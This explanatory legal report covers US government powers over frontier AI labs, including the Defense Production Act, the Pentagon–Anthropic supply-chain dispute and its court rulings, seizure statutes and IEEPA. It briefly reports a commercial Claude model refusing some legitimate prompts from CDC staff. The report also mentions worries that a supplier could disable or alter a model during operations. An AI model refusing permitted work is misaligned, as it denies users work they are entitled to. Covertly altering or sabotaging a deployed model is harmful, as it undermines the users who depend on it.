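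The bureau estimated that all the companies together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. If 15 companies had to report, each would spend about 333 hours, which is little work for a company that can afford a training run of this size.

### Was the reporting duty lawful?

The government had a good case for the survey and a somewhat weaker one for the permanent rule. No company seems to have challenged either in court before Trump revoked the order.

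Section 705 doesn't require an emergency or a government purchase, though some critics complained that there was neither. It does require a connection to the Act's purposes, and critics had a stronger argument on that point. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, noted that concerns about broader social harms, such as algorithmic discrimination and job losses, had driven the order, while section 4.2 relied on a Cold War law about national defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security didn't help the government's case when its press release called the information vital for ensuring that AI met "stringent standards for safety and reliability", which sounds more like product regulation than a study of industrial capacity.

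The proposed rule explained the connection to defence more carefully. The bureau argued that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need the most capable models to stay competitive. The government therefore had to know who was building such models, and whether it should stimulate their development. Safety tests mattered because the military can't rely on a model that behaves unpredictably or that an enemy can manipulate. This argument seems convincing for most of the questions. The link to defence is weaker for tests of whether a model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon, because those concern what the public might do with a model more than what industry can supply. The bureau answered that the defence industry also had to prepare for enemies who used AI, and that the government might need to invest in safeguards.

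A second objection was that Commerce was turning a power to conduct studies into permanent regulation. The bureau could point to a long record of surveys under section 705, with questions about companies' finances, research and supply chains. But those surveys usually cover one industry for one assessment, while the AI rule had no end date. The statute's wording favours the government, because it allows the president to collect information "by regulation" and to require reports and record-keeping, both of which fit a continuing duty. Under the 2003 sentence, the power "includes" industry studies, so Congress didn't limit it to them. Critics could reply that an official must define the scope and purpose of each inquiry in advance, and that the open-ended fourth category made this condition almost meaningless.

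Critics could also have argued under the major questions doctrine that Congress never clearly authorized the president to supervise AI development. That argument would have been strong against a licensing system, but the order gave Commerce no power to stop a training run or delay a release, even if a company reported alarming test results. It's hard to see 5,000 hours of paperwork as a matter of vast economic significance. The argument would have been stronger if officials had started using the reports to pressure companies into holding models back.

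The First Amendment objection was that the government can't force companies to speak. Courts usually allow it to demand business facts. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), which concerned reports to the Federal Trade Commission, the Supreme Court allowed such demands if the agency has authority to make the inquiry, the demand isn't too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. Demands for the size of a computing cluster or the result of a test easily meet these conditions. A company would have a better argument against having to give opinions on a contested subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals held that California probably couldn't make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. However, those reports were for publication, whereas AI companies could ask the Commerce Department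 to keep their answers secret.

### What happened after January 2025?

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). Three days later he ordered officials to review what agencies had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with his own AI policy. Commerce had only proposed the reporting rule, not finalized it, so it wasn't legally binding.

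The Trump administration doesn't appear to have sent AI companies a new demand under section 705. In December 2025, Trump told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, according to the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents (2025). Such a standard would rest on the commission's own powers. Trump's June 2026 order on advanced models set up voluntary oversight, though the administration used export controls to put more pressure on labs that year.

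Section 705 itself is still in routine use. In November 2026, the Pentagon and Commerce began surveying about 500 manufacturers to find out what was slowing the use of 3D printing in defence production, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026).

Commerce could require frontier labs to report without a new executive order. Trump revoked the instruction to collect reports from AI companies, but Commerce's authority to collect them comes from Executive Order 13603, the 2012 order that also delegates the priority powers. Commerce would have to follow the Paperwork Reduction Act, under which nobody can be penalized for ignoring a covered survey that lacks a valid approval number. In 2024 the bureau planned to use an approval it already had for its industrial surveys.

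The power might survive even if Congress let the Defense Production Act lapse on 11 December. Section 705 lets the president collect information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", and the government would cite that phrase to keep sending surveys. A company that didn't want to answer would reply that section 705 had expired with the rest of the Act, since it isn't on the short list of provisions that Congress has exempted from the expiry date.

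## Can the Pentagon force a company to supply AI without its usage limits?

The Pentagon would have a weak case for using the Defense Production Act to force a company to supply AI without its usage limits, although no court has ruled on the question. In February 2026, the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, threatened to use the Act this way against Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude. It instead excluded Anthropic from its supply chain as a security risk, under two procurement statutes. A federal court in California has set aside the exclusion under one statute, and an appeals court in Washington has upheld it under the other.

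### What Anthropic had agreed to sell

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through Anthropic's partner companies. That July, the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Neither side disputes these facts, which come from the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the main ruling in the California case.

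Anthropic gave the department looser terms than it gave its commercial customers. The department could, for example, use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But the terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

These limits were contractual promises that Anthropic could not enforce technically. Once it had delivered a model, it couldn't see the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Anthropic could have sued if the department had broken the terms, but it might never have found out about the breach.

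In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

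According to the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the department held that the military, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, had a more practical complaint. He said Anthropic's leaders stated at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. A commander would have good reason to dislike that arrangement, even if the company always granted the exception.

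### The ultimatum and the ban

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. On 24 February, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the language. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its affiliates or any other agency. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its services without its usage limits.

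Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during the phase-out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, and that Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months.

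Anthropic replied that it wouldn't change its position and that Hegseth had no legal authority for such a broad ban. The formal notices were much narrower. On 4 March, the company received two letters, one under each procurement statute, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the designation applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department, so it didn't affect the vast majority of customers.

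That same morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract: "I think we are very close here." But they didn't reach a deal, and the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### What the two procurement statutes allow

The older statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, goes back to 2010, when Congress worried that a global technology industry left military systems open to attack. It lets the Defense Secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command or weapons. Before doing so, he must:

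1. Consult procurement officials. The department's own rules also require a risk assessment by the Under Secretary for Intelligence.
2. Determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available.
3. Notify the relevant committees of Congress and explain the basis for the decision.

The newer statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It is broader in some ways but gives the supplier more procedural rights.

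| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Defense Department | Heads of federal agencies generally |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Similar acts, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Warning to the supplier | The statute doesn't require one | Notice and a chance to respond, which the agency can postpone if the matter is urgent |
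| Where the supplier sues | An ordinary federal trial court | The D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals |
| Result for Anthropic | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

Both statutes control what the government buys, directly or through its contractors, but don't let the Defense Secretary regulate a contractor's private business. An aircraft maker might have to remove Claude from a targeting system it builds for the Air Force, but could still use Claude to answer emails from airlines. Hegseth ignored this distinction in his announcement.

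The statutes also don't require the excluded company to do anything. Anthropic kept its weights, its two limits and its other customers, whereas a rated order would have required it to perform a contract that it preferred to lose. The government has wide freedom to choose its suppliers, and companies have no general right to a government contract, but the government needs authority from a statute to compel a company to serve.

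An exclusion can still be very expensive. Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A company that depended more on defence work might well have accepted the department's terms.

### How the courts ruled

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. It needed two because a company excluded under the 2018 law must petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days (Hickey, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, 2026).

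In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March. Within hours, according to Breaking Defense (2026), Michael posted that the designation under section 4713 was still "in full force and effect" because her order didn't cover it. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that designation while it considered the case. The judges were reluctant to manage how the department obtained AI during an active military conflict, and weighed this against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

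On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. She found that section 3252 didn't cover Anthropic's conduct and that the department had skipped required steps. The department's records didn't show which less intrusive measures it had considered. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from doing any business with the company, and that the government had violated the Constitution by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism and denying it a fair hearing.

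The department's evidence was thin. Its whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. By August, the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a backdoor into deployed models. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, leaving only the argument that it couldn't trust the company.

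The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), ruling against Anthropic by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas held that under section 4713 the risk can come from anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it won't do something, even for good reasons. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", he wrote in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic's lack of a remote "kill switch" didn't help its case, because the company shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the department would need new versions.

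The majority also excused the lack of advance notice. The department had sent its supporting materials on 19 March, considered Anthropic's response and refused in June to change its decision, so the majority reasoned that an earlier hearing would have made no difference. It also said the department could make "a clean break" without studying every possible use of Claude in search of a milder measure.

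Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. During oral argument in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In her dissent, she noted that the statute lists "manipulate" beside sabotage and malicious functions, and concluded that it covers only deliberate subversion. On that reading, it doesn't cover a supplier that openly enforces its contract. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

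Henderson's reading seems more natural. Almost every software maker decides what its next version will and won't do, so under the majority's reading nearly every software supplier could be a supply-chain risk. But Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 when it could have copied "an adversary" from the older law, and the majority was entitled to give that change some weight.

The two courts conflict on the First Amendment, over largely the same events, but not on the statutes. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition in section 3252. On the First Amendment, its majority reasoned from the timeline, in an extract published in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, and the department still gave it a large contract. The department acted only after Anthropic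 refused a contract term, so the majority concluded that it was responding to the refusal rather than the campaigning.

This is a good argument, but Michael's memo weakens it. He wrote that the risk had increased partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The official justification therefore included a complaint about speech.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled on the petition as of late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive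 in three major cases since 2018. The section 4713 exclusion remains in place in the meantime.

### Could the Defense Production Act have removed the limits?

Hegseth spoke of using the Act to designate Anthropic as essential to national security, but Title I has no such step. Its priority power applies to individual contracts. The department never issued an order, so its lawyers never had to defend one in court. The strength of their case would have depended on whether the order was for Claude on its existing terms, Claude without the two limits, or a differently trained model.

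#### The existing product on its existing terms

The Act clearly supports an order for Claude Gov with the two limits still in the contract. Anthropic already supplied Claude Gov, and the department could have required the company to fill its order before those of commercial customers. But that wouldn't have helped in the dispute, because the department already had Claude and wasn't waiting behind other customers for it.

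#### The same product without the limits

Forcing a company to supply AI without its usage limits is closest to what Hegseth threatened. The government's best argument is that section 101 lets the president require a company to accept any contract he thinks necessary if the company is "capable" of performing it. Anthropic was plainly capable, because the limits were only contractual and it could have removed them by agreeing to new terms, without any engineering work.

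Anthropic could have pointed to the rest of the sentence in section 101, which lets the president compel acceptance "for the purpose of assuring such priority". This wording suggests that Congress wanted the government to be served first, not to have the power to change the terms of a deal. The Pentagon wanted broader permission to use the product, which has nothing to do with priority.

The Commerce Department's regulation also helps the company, because it lets a supplier insist on its "regularly established terms of sale or payment" if it doesn't discriminate among customers. The two sides would have disagreed about whether the limits were such terms:

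- The government could say that "terms of sale or payment" means things like price, credit and delivery, and doesn't cover what a buyer does with the product afterwards. It could add that terms negotiated with one customer aren't regularly established.
- Anthropic could say that software companies routinely sell permission to use a product for some purposes and not others, so use restrictions are central to the sale. The two limits had been in every version of its terms for the department, and its commercial terms were stricter.

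Anthropic has the stronger argument. A company would have a much weaker case if it had waived the same limits for another customer or invented them after the order arrived. Section 707's ban on worse terms for rated orders also supports Anthropic, since the ban would be odd if the government could choose its own terms.

However, the department could have asked Commerce to override the refusal. Anthropic would then have had to rely on the statute itself, with a less certain result. Its wording on priority still favours the company, but judges might be reluctant to interfere during a war, as the D.C. Circuit was in April.

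The department got Claude through partner companies, so it could also have sent one of them a rated order for a Claude-based service covering all lawful uses. The partner could object that its agreement with Anthropic didn't let it supply that. If it complied anyway, it could cite section 707's protection from liability, but Anthropic could ask a court to stop it from breaching the agreement. This approach is untested, and it would work only for models the partner already had, since Anthropic could refuse to deliver newer versions.

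Arguments from each side's supporters about the limits don't settle the question either. Hegseth claimed that Anthropic wanted a "veto power" over military operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, made a more careful version of this argument after Lin's ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) wrote that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. That is a sensible reason to choose another supplier. But he also wrote that a company may decline the government's business, and an order under the Act would take away that choice.

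#### A retrained model

Even without the contract's limits, the model might not have done everything the department asked. Commercial versions of Claude have three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and forbids some uses in its contracts. Claude Gov's monitoring can't intervene, so without the contractual limits, the model's trained behaviour is the main thing that could still prevent some uses.

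Something like this happened in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix the problem, and the court record contains no sign that the agency blamed Anthropic. The department's lawyers still cited the incident repeatedly.

If the department had ordered Anthropic to change Claude's trained behaviour, the company could have refused on the ground that it doesn't supply such a model. Anthropic can't update a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it, so the order would have been for a new product.

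The government could reply that Anthropic already made special models for national security customers, so one more version was part of its normal business. That argument might work for a small change, such as making the model less likely to refuse a public health agency's questions about pathogens. It is much less convincing for lethal autonomous weapons, because Anthropic had never sold a model to run them and didn't think it could make a reliable one. A company can also validly refuse an order that it is unable to fulfill.

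The government might instead try an allocation order that makes the changes a condition. But allocating usually means deciding who gets a service that already exists. An order to design a different service would stretch that usual meaning, and a court might expect clearer authority from Congress. An order to retrain a model would also give the company a free-speech argument, to the extent that the model's trained responses express the company's choices.

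Even a valid order would be hard to enforce, because researchers could resign rather than do the work. If those who stayed delivered a mediocre model, the government would struggle to prove that they had deliberately done poor work.

### Can a supplier be both a risk and essential?

Lin thought the two threats were inconsistent. Wanting to use the Defense Production Act implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, yet a few days later the department called the company a danger to national security. She also noted that Michael kept negotiating after the designation, and that in April senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. News reports around that time indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying the model.

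The government answered that the problem was trust. At oral argument in May, its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, cited a "very real prospect of new red lines" and an "increasingly hostile posture" in the negotiations, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). On this view, Claude's usefulness made the risk worse, because an army has more to fear from a dispute with its only supplier of an important part than from one with a company it barely uses.

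That answer shows there is no strict contradiction, but it fits some of the department's fears better than others. If officials worried that Anthropic would insist on its contract terms at a bad moment, an order removing those terms would help. But forcing the company to keep supplying Claude would make little sense if they really believed it might sabotage the model. Hegseth's threat therefore suggests that he was mainly worried about the terms. Section 3252 fits that concern poorly because it deals with adversaries and subversion.

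Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of section 4713, a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive, so the government doesn't have to choose between the two explanations. That reading could give the department much of what it wanted from the Defense Production Act, at least with other companies. Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, also expects the ruling to leave contractors less certain of where they stand (*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). A company that gives up defence work can still keep its model and its limits, but one that wants to keep its defence contracts now has a strong reason to drop the limits without being ordered to.

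## When can the government seize a company's facilities for refusing an order?

Two old statutes let the president seize a company's facilities for refusing an order. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 applies in peacetime, but only to goods meant exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy programme. The industrial mobilization statute covers more kinds of goods, but only when the country is at war or about to be. Congress wrote both with factories in mind, and a frontier lab could argue quite convincingly that neither covers its models. Even if a seizure were lawful, the government might not have enough people to run the data centre.

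### The power that Congress let lapse

The Defense Production Act once let the government requisition materials, property and facilities under Title II, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Production Act*. The president had to find that the need was immediate and that he had tried every other way of getting the property on fair terms. When Truman took the steel mills in 1952, he had not met the conditions of either seizure law, Title II or section 18. His lawyers called the Title II procedure "much too cumbersome" for the crisis.

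Title II expired on 30 June 1953, as Nicastro (2024) noted in testimony to Congress. If a company refuses a rated order, the Act now allows the government only to prosecute it or seek an injunction, and neither puts officials in charge of a lab's servers. The two surviving seizure statutes are separate from the Act and have no expiry date, so they would remain in force even if Congress let the Act lapse on 11 December.

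### What the two statutes allow

| | Section 18 (50 U.S.C. 3816) | Industrial mobilization statute (10 U.S.C. 4882) |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Whenever the president determines that prompt delivery is in the interest of national security | "In time of war or when war is imminent" |
| What the government can order | "Articles or materials" that Congress has authorized it to buy exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy programme | "Necessary products or materials" of a type the company usually makes or could make |
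| Role of Congress | 60 days' notice of any order above $25 million | None |
| What the government can seize | "Any plant, mine, or other facility" of the company | A plant that makes arms, ammunition or necessary military supplies, or that could readily do so |
| Payment | Fair compensation for goods, rental for a seized facility | The same |
| Maximum penalty | Three years in prison and a $50,000 fine, for wilful refusal | Three years in prison and a fine, with no mention of wilfulness |
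| How long possession lasts | No stated limit | No stated limit, but the plant must make products needed in war or when war is imminent |

Section 18, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry*, works in four steps:

1. The president determines that the armed forces or the atomic energy programme need prompt delivery. The 1948 law told him to consult the National Security Resources Board first, but a reorganization in 1953 abolished both the board and the duty to consult it.
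2. If the order is worth more than $25 million, the government notifies the Armed Services Committees of both houses and waits for 60 days of continuous session.
3. A department places the order and tells the company that it comes under section 18. The company must put the order ahead of all others, to the extent the president prescribes.
4. If the company refuses or fails to deliver, the president can take immediate possession of its facility and have any government agency run it.

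The waiting period would be a real obstacle for AI orders. An order like the Pentagon's in the earlier example, for about $328 million of computing time, would be far above the $25 million limit. Sixty days of session can take much longer than 60 calendar days because longer recesses don't count. The count also stops when a Congress adjourns for the last time, so the count for a notice sent in December 2026 would probably have to start again with the new Congress in January. The government could split a large purchase into orders below the limit, but the company would call that evasion.

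Section 18 also lets either house block a large order during those 60 days. The Supreme Court struck down this kind of legislative veto in *Chadha*. A court would probably remove the veto but keep the notice requirement and the waiting period, since Congress can lawfully require both. But a company could argue that Congress would never have allowed such large orders without the veto, and that the power to place them is therefore invalid too.

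The U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization* statute has no such delay, and it allows the head of any department to place the order on the president's behalf.

Both laws leave a company less room to argue than the Defense Production Act does. The Commerce Department's regulation lets a company reject a rated order for something it doesn't supply, but under section 18 the president can answer that objection by determining that its plant "can be readily converted" to making the item. The company also can't refuse because it disagrees about price, since it must deliver first and settle the price later. The government can also seize a plant whose owner won't produce the "kind or quality" ordered. That wording would have suited the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic better than the Defense Production Act's wording about priority, if a model counts as an article at all.

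As with rated orders, general federal sentencing law can raise a company's fine, in this case to $500,000 or more. Under Section 18, the company's officers can also go to prison.

### Does an undeclared conflict count as war?

Congress last declared war in 1942, so a president who wanted to use the industrial mobilization statute would probably have to rely on an undeclared conflict, such as the 2026 war with Iran.

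Courts have interpreted "war" differently in different laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Declarations of War and Authorizations for the Use of Military Force*. One court held that a law extending the deadline for some prosecutions when the United States "is at war" did not apply to the 1990–91 Gulf War, which Congress had authorized but not declared. Courts also refused to let the military try civilians "in time of war" unless Congress had declared war. But they applied a similar deadline rule in military law to hostilities that Congress had neither declared nor authorized.

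A company would cite the stricter cases and add that this statute, too, carries possible prison sentences. The government's best reply is that the statute uses the word "imminent". Congress won't usually have declared a war that hasn't started, so the statute must leave the president some discretion to decide when war is imminent. Judges would be reluctant to overrule that decision, so a lab would probably do better to argue about the meaning of "plant".

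A naval procurement law of 1917, also still in the U.S. Code, applies only "in time of war", not when war is merely imminent, and concerns ships, aircraft and war material. It lets the president take over a factory even if the owner hasn't refused an order. Its definition of a factory includes a building used for "any process". The government might try to argue that this covers a data centre, but a court would probably reject that reading because the rest of the law is plainly about shipyards and munitions works.

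### What happened in past seizures

No president appears to have seized a plant under section 18, but President George H. W. Bush invoked its power to place orders. The Defense Production Act had lapsed in October 1990, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, while the United States was preparing to fight Iraq. On 8 January 1991, Bush signed Executive Order 12742, which used section 18 and the other two seizure laws as a substitute. He delegated the ordering powers to the departments but kept the seizure powers.

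An administration might be able to fall back on Bush's order if the Act lapses again. Haynes Boone did not consider this option in its advice to contractors during the 2025 lapse. This fallback would cover much less than the Act does, because section 18 doesn't mention services.

Rozenshtein (2026), writing in Lawfare at the time, described Hegseth's February 2026 threat against Anthropic as one under the Defense Production Act, so Hegseth doesn't seem to have threatened the company with section 18.

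The industrial mobilization statute has more history because it descends from section 120 of the National Defense Act of 1916. In 1918 the gunmaker Smith & Wesson made its workers promise not to join a union and rejected a National War Labor Board ruling against the practice. That September the War Department took over its factory in Springfield, Massachusetts, and kept it until after the armistice. When workers at munitions plants in Bridgeport, Connecticut, defied the board by striking, President Wilson threatened to end their draft exemptions.

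Presidents Roosevelt and Truman ordered roughly fifty or sixty seizures between 1941 and 1946. Counts vary, partly because some orders covered whole industries, such as the railways and the coal mines. Most seizures arose from labour disputes in which a union or an employer had rejected an official settlement. In June 1943 Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act over Roosevelt's veto. The Act expressly allowed the president to seize plants when a labour dispute threatened war production, and required the government to return a plant within 60 days of restoring its productive efficiency. It has since expired, and neither surviving statute sets such a deadline.

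Little usually changed inside a seized plant. An officer posted a notice, the managers stayed, and the strikers came back because they were willing to work for the government while officials sorted out the dispute. But if an AI lab's leaders refused an order and its researchers agreed with them, seizing the lab would remove the leaders without giving the researchers any reason to cooperate.

Few wartime owners refused to supply the government. In October 1944, the Navy seized the Lord Manufacturing Company of Erie, Pennsylvania, which made vibration-damping parts, after a disagreement about prices. This is one of the nearest parallels to a dispute over an AI lab's contract terms. The well-known cases concerned unions, prices or bad management, and none seems to have involved an owner who thought the product too dangerous to supply. The Defense Production Act has no such precedent either,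 according to an expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*.

#### Montgomery Ward

The most famous seizure involved Montgomery Ward, a retail and mail-order company. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to obey a War Labor Board order to extend a union contract. In April 1944 Roosevelt told the Commerce Department to take over the company's Chicago premises. Avery wouldn't leave his office, so soldiers carried him out. The government gave the premises back about two weeks later, after the union won an election among the staff. Avery continued to defy the board, and in December the Army seized Ward's properties in seven cities.

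The government asked a federal court to confirm that its seizure of Montgomery Ward's facilities was legal. The War Labor Disputes Act covered any plant, mine or facility equipped for the "manufacture, production, or mining" of things useful to the war. In January 1945, Judge Philip Sullivan ruled that the Act didn't cover Ward's shops and warehouses because Ward distributed goods and did not produce them. He also rejected the argument that the president could seize them under his constitutional powers.

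In June the Seventh Circuit Court of Appeals reversed his ruling, two to one. The majority read "production" broadly enough to include distributing goods that the war economy needed. The Army returned the properties in October, before the Supreme Court could hear the case, and the Court ordered the lower court to dismiss it as moot. The Supreme Court therefore never decided how far a seizure law written for producers applies to other companies.

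Ward's managers had also shown how much a hostile company can obstruct a seizure. The Army held some of the buildings but didn't control the whole business that supplied them, and it had to operate them without the company's cooperation.

### Could these laws reach a frontier lab?

#### Are models "articles or materials"?

Section 18 probably does not cover access to AI models, because a lab that sells access is providing a service and the section covers only "articles or materials". Congress added services to the Defense Production Act but never to section 18. The industrial mobilization statute refers to "products or materials", which helps the government only slightly more.

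It is less clear whether the government could seize weights. The most useful precedent for a lab is *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015). A company had sent digital models for making dental aligners electronically from Pakistan to Texas, and the commission tried to block them as imported "articles". The Federal Circuit Court of Appeals held, two to one, that "articles" in that trade law meant material things, not electronic data.

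The government could reply that the ruling concerned a different statute, and that it would take delivery of the weights on a physical drive. Using a drive might satisfy the word "article", but it would look like a trick if the government only wanted the data. The lab has the better case under the ordinary meaning of the 1948 law. The government would have a stronger case under the industrial mobilization statute, because people call software a product, but it would also have to show that the lab "manufactures" military supplies.

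#### Can a commercial model be exclusively for the armed forces?

A lab would have a weaker argument if it objected that section 18 can't cover a model it also sells to banks and schools. The section gives military orders precedence over private ones, which would be pointless if it applied only to plants without private customers. A more sensible test is who will use the particular items ordered. Bush's 1991 order supports this reading, because it refers to delivering articles "for the exclusive use of the armed forces". A copy of the weights on a closed Pentagon network would pass this test, but a copy shared with a civilian agency would not, unless it was for the atomic energy programme.

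Congress must also have authorized the procurement. A general budget for military AI might be enough, but a lab would ask the government to identify the law that authorized this purchase.

#### Is a data centre a "plant" or "facility"?

Section 18 covers plants, mines and "other facility", which in everyday English includes a data centre. But courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before it, so the lab could argue that a facility must produce physical goods, as a plant or a mine does. Judge Sullivan would probably have agreed, but the Seventh Circuit majority probably would not have. An office full of researchers is harder to bring within section 18. The industrial mobilization statute is even narrower. It covers only plants equipped for manufacturing or readily convertible to it.

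Section 18 also allows the government to seize only a facility "of such person", meaning the company that received the order and refused it. If a lab rents accelerators by the hour from a cloud company, the lab's refusal doesn't allow the government to seize the cloud company's data centre. The government could send the cloud company its own order, but computing time is a service, and the cloud company might comply, which would leave no refusal to justify a seizure. A lab that leases and operates an entire data centre would be at greater risk of having it seized.

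#### What would possession achieve?

Suppose an AI company owns a data centre, keeps its model's weights there and refuses an order that a court later finds valid. Officials could enter the building and take control of the machines. If they could get past the encryption, they could run the current model for the Pentagon, which might be all they wanted.

The government would still need people to keep the system working. Neither statute requires employees to stay, and section 18 preserves federal and state employment standards at a seized facility. The wartime labour law made it a crime to organize a strike at a plant in government possession, though individuals could still quit. Section 18 has no such restriction on strikes. The government's best option might be to offer the staff more money.

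Seizure is also a poor way to stop AI development. Under section 18, the government may operate a facility "for the production of" the articles it needs. The industrial mobilization statute likewise lets it make products in the plant. If officials took over a data centre to switch it off, they would be using a law meant for obtaining supplies to stop production, and the lab could still train elsewhere.

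Both statutes describe the payment for a seized facility as rental, which suggests that the owner eventually gets it back. A wartime officer who returned a factory could keep only the goods it had made, but an official who returned a data centre could keep a complete copy of the model's weights. Neither statute clearly allows or forbids keeping such a copy.

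## What does the International Emergency Economic Powers Act allow against a US company?

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president cut a US company's ties with foreigners, but probably doesn't let him take the company over. In a declared emergency, he can freeze a foreign investor's shares in a frontier lab, ban sales to foreign customers and stop the lab from using a foreign data centre. But nearly all of these powers apply only to property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, so the Act is hard to use on model weights that an American company owns and keeps in the United States.

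### Why Congress split it from the Trading with the Enemy Act

Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to control dealings with Germany and its allies. *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024), a history written for Congress, traces how the 1917 law grew into a general power over the economy. In March 1933, President Roosevelt cited the law to close every bank in the country, although the United States wasn't at war and most of the transactions he stopped were domestic. Three days later, Congress amended the law to cover peacetime emergencies. In December 1941, Congress added the power to take title to foreign-owned property. President Johnson used the law in 1968 to limit American companies' investments abroad, citing an emergency that Truman had declared over Korea.

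In 1977 a House committee called the Trading with the Enemy Act "essentially an unlimited grant of authority" over the domestic and international economy. Congress restricted that law to wartime and wrote IEEPA, with narrower powers, for other emergencies. According to a Senate report, the new Act would not let the president vest property (take ownership of it), seize records or "regulate purely domestic economic transactions". An AI lab would quote that line in court. But the report isn't part of the statute, and Congress restored a limited vesting power in 2001.

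### When the president can use it

An order under the Act normally has to meet three conditions, which appear in the United States Code Annotated's *International Emergency Economic Powers*:

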